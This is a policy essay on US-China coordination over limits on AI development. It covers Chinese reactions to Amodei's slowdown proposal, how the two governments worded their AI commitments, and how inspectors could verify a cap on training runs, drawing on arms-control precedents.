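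The state-backed newspaper Global Times attacked the essay the next day. 北京日报's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) is the Beijing Daily's repost of the Chinese text, and its title accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script. The article concedes that AI's rapid progress has brought real dangers that all of humanity shares, including loss of control. It objects to the order of Amodei's plan, which by its account is to choke off China's supply first and negotiate a conditional joint slowdown afterwards. An English version, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" worldwide.

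The foreign ministry's response was milder. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. He rejected Amodei's approach but left room for an agreed limit.

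Stan also mistakenly presents a statement by China's commerce ministry about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to Amodei. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the statement on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. The ministry was answering American accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models on an industrial scale. It threatened countermeasures and offered talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation".

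The chip passages may have led Beijing to reject an appeal it might otherwise have welcomed. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, came close to saying this when he told the Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while trying to slow its progress. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made a similar point to the Associated Press, asking what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to compute.

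But one episode cannot show how much the framing mattered. There is no reaction from Beijing to a version without the chip passages to compare it with, and at least three other factors could explain the hostility.

Amodei himself is one of them. Anthropic had already published a paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in compute. It also competes with Chinese developers, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company's position. Distrust of the company goes beyond state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared post by a DeepSeek researcher who especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The same proposal might have been received better if it had come from, say, a Swiss university.

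The timing also gave Chinese officials reason to sound firm. American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation only days earlier, and Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI on 24 September.

The third possibility is that Chinese state media would have made the charge of containment whatever the essay said. On 16 September, the Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought that the Americans calling for a slowdown and the Americans opposing one both wanted to contain China. If supporters and opponents of a limit attract the same accusation, better wording will not do much to avoid it. But both camps had talked about staying ahead of China, so the experts may have been reacting to that.

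American critics made the opposite complaint, summed up in the headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If a plan that keeps chips from China can look like a gift to China, a president who accepted MIRI's thresholds would face a much stronger political backlash.

Amodei published a second part of the essay on 30 November. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Part 2 says little about international coordination. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead and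 look for ways to slow China down.

A pause of this kind would be a very strong signal, because a government interested only in winning would not pause. It would also be risky, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause. A ceiling that took effect only once both countries had signed would be a weaker signal, but Washington would risk much less by offering it.

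### Reciprocity and bounded scope

Several months before the essay, Chinese specialists had described what they would accept. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected their views after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Cai Cuihong, who helps run an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, stated the clearest conditions.

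Her first is reciprocity. The two countries could exchange reports of safety incidents, methods for evaluating models and techniques for detecting deepfakes. But China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Her objection is about who writes the rules as well as whom they bind, so even an identical limit on both countries might not satisfy her if Washington had written it alone.

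Her second condition is that cooperation be limited to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI in nuclear command. She warned against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Chip controls expanded four times under one president, which helps explain why she would want the boundary in writing. She also wants poorer countries to have a part in global AI governance, so that it does not become a closed club.

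Cai does not speak for the government, and exchanging incident reports is a much smaller step than capping training runs. But her conditions suggest that the hostility in September was not a rejection of all cooperation. Xiao Qian, for example, criticised Amodei's motives in September but in May had recommended joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. She had also called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow areas in which the two countries clearly share a danger.

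MIRI's draft fits Cai's conditions well on reciprocity, since its thresholds are the same for both countries, but poorly on scope. It would stop nearly all civilian and military frontier training and restrict scientific research. A narrower rule, such as requiring both governments to report every serious loss-of-control incident, would fit the conditions far better and demand little of either side. It would also allow every large training run to continue.

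## Separate announcements of the same commitment

Cai Cuihong objected to rules that the United States had defined alone. To address her objection, negotiators could settle privately what both countries will do, and each government could then announce it as national policy in its own words, without endorsing the other's demand. Beijing could present a cap on training runs as part of its own risk framework, while Washington could present the same cap as a national security measure. Quek and Johnston's result for appeals to a "peaceful identity" gives this approach some support.

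The weakness of separate announcements is that the two texts can promise different things. If a government can plausibly deny that it conceded anything, it can often also claim that it never made a commitment.

### Four ways to announce a limit

Two governments can put the same commitment on record in at least four ways. They can approve a joint text, publish matching readouts (each government's own account of a meeting), make parallel unilateral pledges, or each write the limit into their own domestic rules.

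| Form | What is binding | What the rival can check | What each leader can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint text | A treaty binds in international law; a joint declaration binds only politically | Conduct, against one agreed wording | He negotiated as an equal, though opponents can point to his signature |
| Matching readouts | Nothing in law | Whether the two accounts agree | The other leader came round to his view |
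| Parallel pledges | Nothing in law, and either side can withdraw alone | Conduct, where it is visible, against each side's own promise | He acted freely, or acted first |
| Matching domestic rules | Companies and agencies at home, until the government changes the rule | The published rule, but enforcement only in part | The rule is national policy and owes nothing to the rival |

Domestic rules have the most day-to-day force because a regulator can fine companies that break them. But the rival state cannot stop them from being repealed. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, bound American developers until his successor revoked it.

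A joint text can state where the two sides disagree. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the American and Chinese governments set out their differing views in separate passages. This gave each government some of the freedom of a separate announcement, while both could still cite the same text.

### From Geneva to Lima

Separate announcements help only if the two sides have agreed on a commitment to announce. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. In its readout, the United States called the discussion candid and constructive and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. China used its own readout to complain about American restrictions on its AI industry. Each government could tell its public that it had stood firm, but neither had a commitment to report.

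When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House announced that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The two accounts matched closely enough that *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay published by China Focus in 2026, calls them a "joint statement".

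China had resisted a public declaration until Biden and Xi met, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. The United States had adopted the principle a month earlier, when a national security memorandum from Biden barred the use of AI to get round the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Because the rule already bound his own officials, nobody could accuse Biden of giving in to Xi by agreeing to it.

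The commitment also required very little of either country. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. He called human control "a good place to start". Lima therefore shows that Beijing will put an AI commitment in writing when doing so requires almost no material sacrifice. It is much weaker evidence on whether separate readouts would make a more demanding limit acceptable.

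### The September 2026 texts

DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* analysed the "uncertain promise" of the channels that came out of the May 2026 Beijing summit. By July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators were giving a flattering explanation for the planned AI dialogue. They said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

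Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results of the visit late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI, each three sentences long.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
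| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The passages are so alike that officials almost certainly drafted them together. The small differences suit each side. Trump can report "established" as a finished achievement, while "agree on the establishment" commits Beijing to something it has yet to build. An October meeting would have satisfied the American date but not the Chinese one, but that mismatch hardly matters.

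The most visible difference is the name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump could tell Americans that China had adopted his term without Chinese readers seeing any sign of it.

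Using different terms is harmless as long as both mean the same technology. But many researchers, including MIRI's, reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. If the two governments ever added obligations to the channel, an American official could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely powerful system, while a Chinese official expected reports of incidents involving any AI.

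Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz also found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. The September wording leaves open whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei, so neither government could prove that the other had broken its promise.

The rest of the two documents shows more plainly how separate texts protect a leader. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the White House reported that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that work was continuing on American concerns about the supply of rare earths, whose export China had restricted. The Chinese list, printed in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions neither coal nor rare earths, though it includes two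 giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Beijing left out the items that looked most like concessions, and if the coal purchases fall short, Washington will have no published Chinese promise to cite.

Both governments claimed fairness and reciprocity. The White House titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China, in its first point, promised a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The US administration also reassured its own supporters. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

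### What went missing in Shenzhen

Expectations for the next summit were more specific. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

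The Chinese readout, in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence from Xi on AI. He wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout attributes the term "super intelligence" to Trump alone, and it mentions neither testing before release nor the incident channel.

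Xi had already used the phrase in the September talks, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). It had a weaker status than the Lima commitment, in which both leaders affirmed human control over nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, the Chinese government recorded human control of AI as something Xi had called for, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

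The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC about a much bigger result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions he gave of it: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

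The three versions are different rules. The first would require a person to take part when a drone picks a target. Under the last, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave every target that day to software. Neither government put any of the three in a written statement. More than a week after the summit, neither had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

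Xi may have accepted the principle but refused to publish it, because a written limit on military AI would look like the arms control that Beijing distrusts. Or Bessent may have turned Xi's general remark about human control into a military commitment that Xi never made. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

Even a published sentence might have left a large gap. Breaking Defense reports that China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight and nobody can switch it off. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China can support a ban on autonomous weapons while keeping nearly every system it might build. If Beijing applied that definition to Bessent's second version, it could satisfy "not autonomous" by doing little more than fitting an off switch.

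The Shenzhen understanding covers far more than the Lima commitment, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it has much less standing. A future Chinese spokesman could point out that China never published it, and a future American president could dismiss it as a remark in a television interview.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Separate pledges have occasionally produced large, fast weapons cuts. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and the warheads of battlefield missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, meant for battlefield use, from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American cuts depend on its answer.

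Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with a promise to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines, to take tactical weapons off ships and submarines, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the pledges for Russia in January 1992. Neither side signed anything, and each leader could present his cuts as his own decision.

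Formal arms control was much slower. The two countries began negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons, in 1982 and signed it in July 1991, but it did not take effect until December 1994. Gorbachev answered Bush's announcement in only eight days. American bombers came off alert almost at once, and by July 1992 the United States had brought home the tactical weapons Bush had promised to withdraw. Russia had moved the Soviet tactical warheads out of the other former Soviet republics by about the same time.

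Circumstances contributed a lot to the speed. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had made Washington fear that warheads would go missing as the Soviet Union broke up. American short-range weapons in Germany had also lost most of their purpose after reunification. Both governments had good reasons to get rid of what they were giving up, so M was low and may even have been negative.

The pledges included no inspections, data exchange or agreed starting count of warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 13,000 to more than 21,000 warheads, which made later Russian statements about percentage cuts almost impossible to check. In 2004, Stephen Rademaker, an American official, complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises on ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were goodwill gestures, not obligations.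 The US government later estimated that Russia still had up to 2,000 tactical warheads.

Thousands of weapons did leave service, so the initiatives were worth having despite the dispute. A similar AI pledge would probably be more fragile. Rebuilding a stock of nuclear artillery requires factories and takes years, whereas a developer that still had its chips could resume a banned training run within days. Today's rival governments also want more advanced AI, while in 1991 Washington and Moscow had little use for nuclear shells.

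### Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

A more modest approach would drop the exchange of pledges. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed it in July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and that each country should make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does.

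Talks would let specialists share methods of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or escape its operators' control. Sheehan accepts that such knowledge can also help someone build a dangerous model. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that add far more safety than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Americans could also learn from China's experience of requiring by law that models be registered and tested, even though they would reject its censorship.

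Each government would also learn from the talks how seriously the other takes a danger. Without any information, leaders in both capitals will assume their rival is ignoring safety to win. Sheehan thinks detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has put serious thought and effort into a risk, though he doesn't expect Americans to believe a Chinese official who claims to be testing for it. He would keep chip controls out of the talks, because safety work done as a grudging concession would not succeed.

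This nearly eliminates the political risk, since neither government asks the other for a concession. But each country will take only the precautions that benefit it regardless of what the other does. A Chinese regulator has good reason to test whether models can help make bioweapons even if no American regulator does. Few governments would cap their most valuable training runs alone, because much of the benefit depends on the rival stopping too. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

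### Deniable wording and enforceable content

The earlier condition for accepting a limit can show where separate announcements are enough. Suppose that the safety benefit B has two parts. The state gains 3 from its own restraint, which makes an accident at home less likely, and 5 from its rival's restraint. It multiplies the 5 by q, its estimate of the chance that the rival keeps its word. With no reward for accepting and no penalty for refusing, the state accepts if

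3 + 5q − M − P ≥ 0

The numbers are again invented.

| Commitment and form | M | P | q | 3 + 5q − M − P | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch, separate readouts | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Accepts |
| Training cap, joint text with inspection | 6 | 5 | 0.9 | −3.5 | Refuses |
| Training cap, separate pledges without inspection | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Refuses |
| Training cap, separate announcements with inspection | 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Accepts |

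The state gives up nothing by observing the nuclear commitment, so it would accept it even if it were certain that the rival would cheat. That may be why two short readouts were enough in Lima. For the training cap, separate pledges reduce the political damage from 5 to 1, but the state would still have to be at least 80% sure that its rival would comply. It has little reason for that confidence, because a government that announced the cap and secretly ignored it would gain 6 and lose only 3 in safety, and both governments can work this out.

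Adding inspection makes the cap acceptable, though only just. If admitting inspectors raised P from 1 to 2, the state would refuse again.

Governments can word their announcements separately and still make the content precise. The September texts differ in the name of the technology and agree on nearly everything else. Each government could likewise publish the same definitions and numbers, such as a FLOP threshold, a starting date and a deadline for reporting incidents, in an announcement otherwise worded for its own public. The China Focus essay suggests that CAISI and its Chinese counterpart jointly define the terms of any shared red lines. A hawk in either capital could still compare the two announcements and find the matching numbers, but he would also see that they bind his rival.

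Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. To give the Shenzhen understanding some content, each government would need to publish, in its own words, which military decisions require a human and whether that person must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

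## Inspection by neutral or joint bodies

Even with a precisely worded limit, each government needs a way to verify that the other is keeping it. For a cap on training runs, that probably means letting inspectors into data centres, which carries a political risk. If the evening news showed American officials walking into one of Alibaba's server halls, Chinese viewers would likely conclude that their government had given in to the United States. Members of Congress would react in much the same way to Chinese officials in a data centre in Texas.

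Who employs the inspectors also affects how many secrets the host loses. An American official who sees how a Chinese company connects its chips can tell American intelligence, and opponents would cite this as proof that the government had let in spies. Inspectors from a neutral body have less reason to pass on what they see, and the host can say it admitted an institution it had agreed to.

### Who does the checking

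Two rival states could inspect each other directly, set up a joint agency, invite an international body, or rely on monitoring devices in or beside AI chips.

| Who checks | Political cost for the host | Why the other side may doubt the result |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's own officials | Highest, though lower if inspections run both ways | Little reason for doubt, since its own people did the work |
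| A joint agency | Lower, because both countries own the agency | The two halves of the staff may disagree and deadlock |
| An international body | Low, if the host sees the body as impartial | The body may lack skilled staff or good information |
| Devices in or beside the chips | No foreign officials on site, but the host may fear a hidden function | The host has the device in its hands and plenty of time to tamper with it |

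A neutral inspectorate that catches few cheats could leave both governments less willing to sign, even if it embarrasses neither. In the earlier example of a training cap, M was 6 and the safety benefit was 3 + 5q, where q is the state's estimate of the chance that its rival keeps its word. The state therefore accepts if the political damage, P, is no more than 5q − 3. If q is 0.9, it can bear political damage of up to 1.5. If weaker inspections lower q to 0.7, it can bear only 0.5, and at 0.6 it can bear none.

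### Inspecting a data centre, step by step

Suppose the two countries have banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, and a Chinese company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents. The company says it uses the chips only for inference, which means running an existing model for customers. Inspectors have to find out whether that is true.

The company starts by declaring its chips. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government has 120 days to give the agreement's technical body a register of every cluster above the size limit. The register lists the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The government updates it at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors can compare the register with chipmakers' sales records. Some Chinese owners would have to declare chips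 smuggled past American export controls, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty.

The inspectors then visit to count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras so that nobody can remove hardware unseen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that governments could do this immediately if they granted access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

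Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. At half speed, 20,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10^19 operations a second, so this site could finish a banned run in roughly 28 hours, using only 1.3% of its computing over the 90 days between declarations. To rule out a banned run, the inspectors have to account for almost 99% of the site's computing in that period.

The threshold therefore affects how intrusive the inspection has to be. If the ban began at 10^26 FLOP, this site could not finish a banned run in 90 days at that speed, even if it did nothing else. Inspectors would only need to count the chips and check that the site was not sharing a run with other data centres. A high threshold is politically easier for the host, but it also permits far more powerful models.

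With the low threshold, the inspectors need the company's log of every job its chips have run. They choose entries at random, rerun those jobs on a separate cluster and compare the results. If 1.3% of the log is falsified to hide a banned run, and rerunning a false entry always exposes it, 230 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.987^230). But rerunning a job requires the company's model and its customers' data. Both sides would have to trust that the separate cluster wouldn't leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

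They consider limits on the cables between chips more promising. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send out text. The operator could divide its hardware into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code.

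Finally, the inspectors report how many chips matched the register, how much of the computing they could account for, and whether the evidence fits the company's declaration. The report omits the model, the customer data and the layout of the building. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance, MIRI's draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

The draft does less to keep secrets from the rival government. Inspectors may pass on only relevant information after a surprise visit, and they may not take data or storage devices away from a monitored training run. But the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A Chinese company could reasonably assume that whatever the inspectors wrote down would reach the US government.

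### What is ready and what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification that states could use to check the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The proposal draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat undetected.

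| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip logs what it does, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers the other side may not trust |
| Network taps | A device intercepts data passing between chips and compares it with the declared job | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, for example, to check that the declared jobs add up | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted clusters |
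| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | It is adversarial, and outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

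The methods closest to being ready are among the hardest for Beijing to accept. A Chinese engineer who reported his employer to a foreign inspectorate might face prosecution for leaking state secrets. MIRI's draft would have governments offer such people asylum, which Beijing would probably see as an invitation to defect. The arrangement would also be lopsided in practice, since American engineers already talk to journalists and testify before Congress.

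Physical inspection avoids some of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review of the technical options, rates it as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The strictest kind of audit, which includes short-notice visits and taking sample chips apart, is not yet feasible.

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles could tell different types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is another reason why a compute threshold is easier to inspect than a capability limit.

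The worst gap is undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden site of that size, running at half speed, could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 23 days. Even the 10,000 figure has limited support. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) acknowledges that its own version of the figure rests on a single analysis of public information, and that it has not properly studied what happens when a state actively hides a site.

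### Why Washington and Beijing would still check for themselves

Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find undeclared ones, so MIRI's draft relies heavily on American and Chinese intelligence. The technical body sets standards, receives declarations and coordinates inspections, while the United States and China each run their own verification alongside it. Scher and colleagues believe both governments will insist on reaching their own conclusions. They also point out that nobody has ever given an international body an intelligence service strong enough to find undeclared sites.

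The draft's on-site checks are not very neutral either. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have approved it in writing. An American official could therefore stop a Chinese university from training a fairly small model, and a Chinese official could do the same in California. The rule is reciprocal, but both governments would find it awkward to explain.

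A neutral body probably could not do the work alone. Few people have run a training cluster of 20,000 chips, and most of them work for American or Chinese companies that pay far more than an international organisation can. An impartial inspector from a country with no large AI developer might miss a falsified log. Either government could also suspect that the other was better at fooling outsiders.

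An inspection body's membership can also make it hard for a rival state to accept. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose that a network of national AI safety institutes should oversee audits and have the power to pause development. They list institutes in the United States, Britain, the European Union, France, Japan, Canada and Singapore. China has since set up a counterpart and could join, but the other members would be the United States and its allies and partners, so China might not see the network as neutral even if European governments did.

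MIRI's draft gives the United States and China equal weight, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But the agreement's Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first members are the two governments. A veto would look suspicious, but a government with something to hide might still prefer that to letting inspectors find it.

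### The chemical weapons inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other. The accused state cannot veto the inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote within 12 hours to stop it.

To protect the host, the convention also lets a government reject an inspector in advance, but not once the team is on its way. It bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from challenge inspection teams. That rule would work badly for AI, because it would exclude Americans and Chinese from the inspections where their expertise would matter most.

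Its rules on secrecy would transfer better. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and remove confidential papers. It can also insist that chemical analysis reveal only whether a banned substance is present. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. An AI inspectorate could copy the limit on analysis by having its instruments report only whether a job matched the company's declaration.

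These arrangements have persuaded nearly every country to accept routine visits to its chemical industry. Challenge inspections are unproven, because no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. The United States, which helped to write the rules, made exceptions for itself. A 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate required that chemical samples from American sites stay in the country. The United States would presumably want similar exceptions for its data centres, and China would then demand them too.

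### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, to rid the country of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Iraq obstructed the commission throughout and denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons.

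UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it relied on governments. They lent it most of its staff, and the United States also supplied spy-plane flights. From the mid-1990s, inspectors secretly listened to Iraqi communications to learn where officials were moving documents and equipment. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the US government had used this work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and had hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system without telling the commission.

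UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq just before American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in. A year later, the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq kept the new body out until November 2002.

Iraq had accepted the inspections only after losing a war, and it was obstructing them long before newspapers reported the spying, so the spying was not the main reason they failed. But the reports confirmed an accusation Iraq had made for years, and they gave its supporters on the Security Council a good argument against UNSCOM. They also helped discredit a body that had done its job fairly well. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

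An AI inspectorate that had to find hidden data centres would need tips from intelligence agencies, as UNSCOM did. It could accept those tips and tell the agencies only its verdicts in return. MIRI's requirement to share everything with both governments is fairer than what happened in Iraq, because China would receive the same material as the United States. Still, every other country that admitted the inspectors would be opening its data centres to two foreign intelligence services.

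### How Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina set up inspections that combined the rival's expertise with an outside observer. Under military governments, both countries had built uranium enrichment plants that could have led to a bomb. Both also refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons.

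In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency, ABACC, with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine nuclear sites, and Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Most are nuclear specialists who work for their own governments and serve the agency when it needs them, so they know what to look for. The IAEA inspects alongside them under a separate agreement, in force since 1994, which reassures other countries that the two are not covering for each other.

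The arrangement also helped both governments politically, because each could present it as a bargain between equals without mentioning the American pressure on them to join the treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, when signing looked much less like giving in.

Outside inspection still caused friction in 2004, when Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. It put panels in front of the centrifuges to protect what it called commercial secrets. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the surrounding pipes and equipment without seeing the centrifuges in full.

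The United States and China would start from a much worse position than Brazil and Argentina, which had no bombs and had both returned to civilian rule. The Brazilian and Argentine presidents had also visited each other's once-secret nuclear plants in the late 1980s, years before regular inspections started, so inspection confirmed a friendship that already existed. American and Chinese leaders could also start with visits, to a few data centres of little importance, but they would do so without that friendship.

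An AI version of ABACC would send Chinese specialists to American data centres and American specialists to Chinese ones, accompanied by a small international team. The inspectors' competence would be less of a worry than with a purely neutral body. News footage of a rival's inspectors would look worse to the public than footage of neutral ones, though each government could also show its own inspectors at work in the other country.

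### Monitoring devices and the Nvidia summons

Devices could let both governments avoid those pictures. Servers at known locations can establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, because a quick reply cannot have come from far away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive. It rates live video tours of data centres as relatively well established. In these tours, a remote auditor tells someone on site where to point the camera.

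The method's origin may hurt it politically. The paper is mainly about enforcing American export controls, and it presents that work as a chance to test tools that could later serve an international agreement. This makes sense as engineering, but Beijing would first encounter the tools as part of the policy it calls containment.

In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again. Soon afterwards, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to track or control it. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, and the regulator published no evidence of one.

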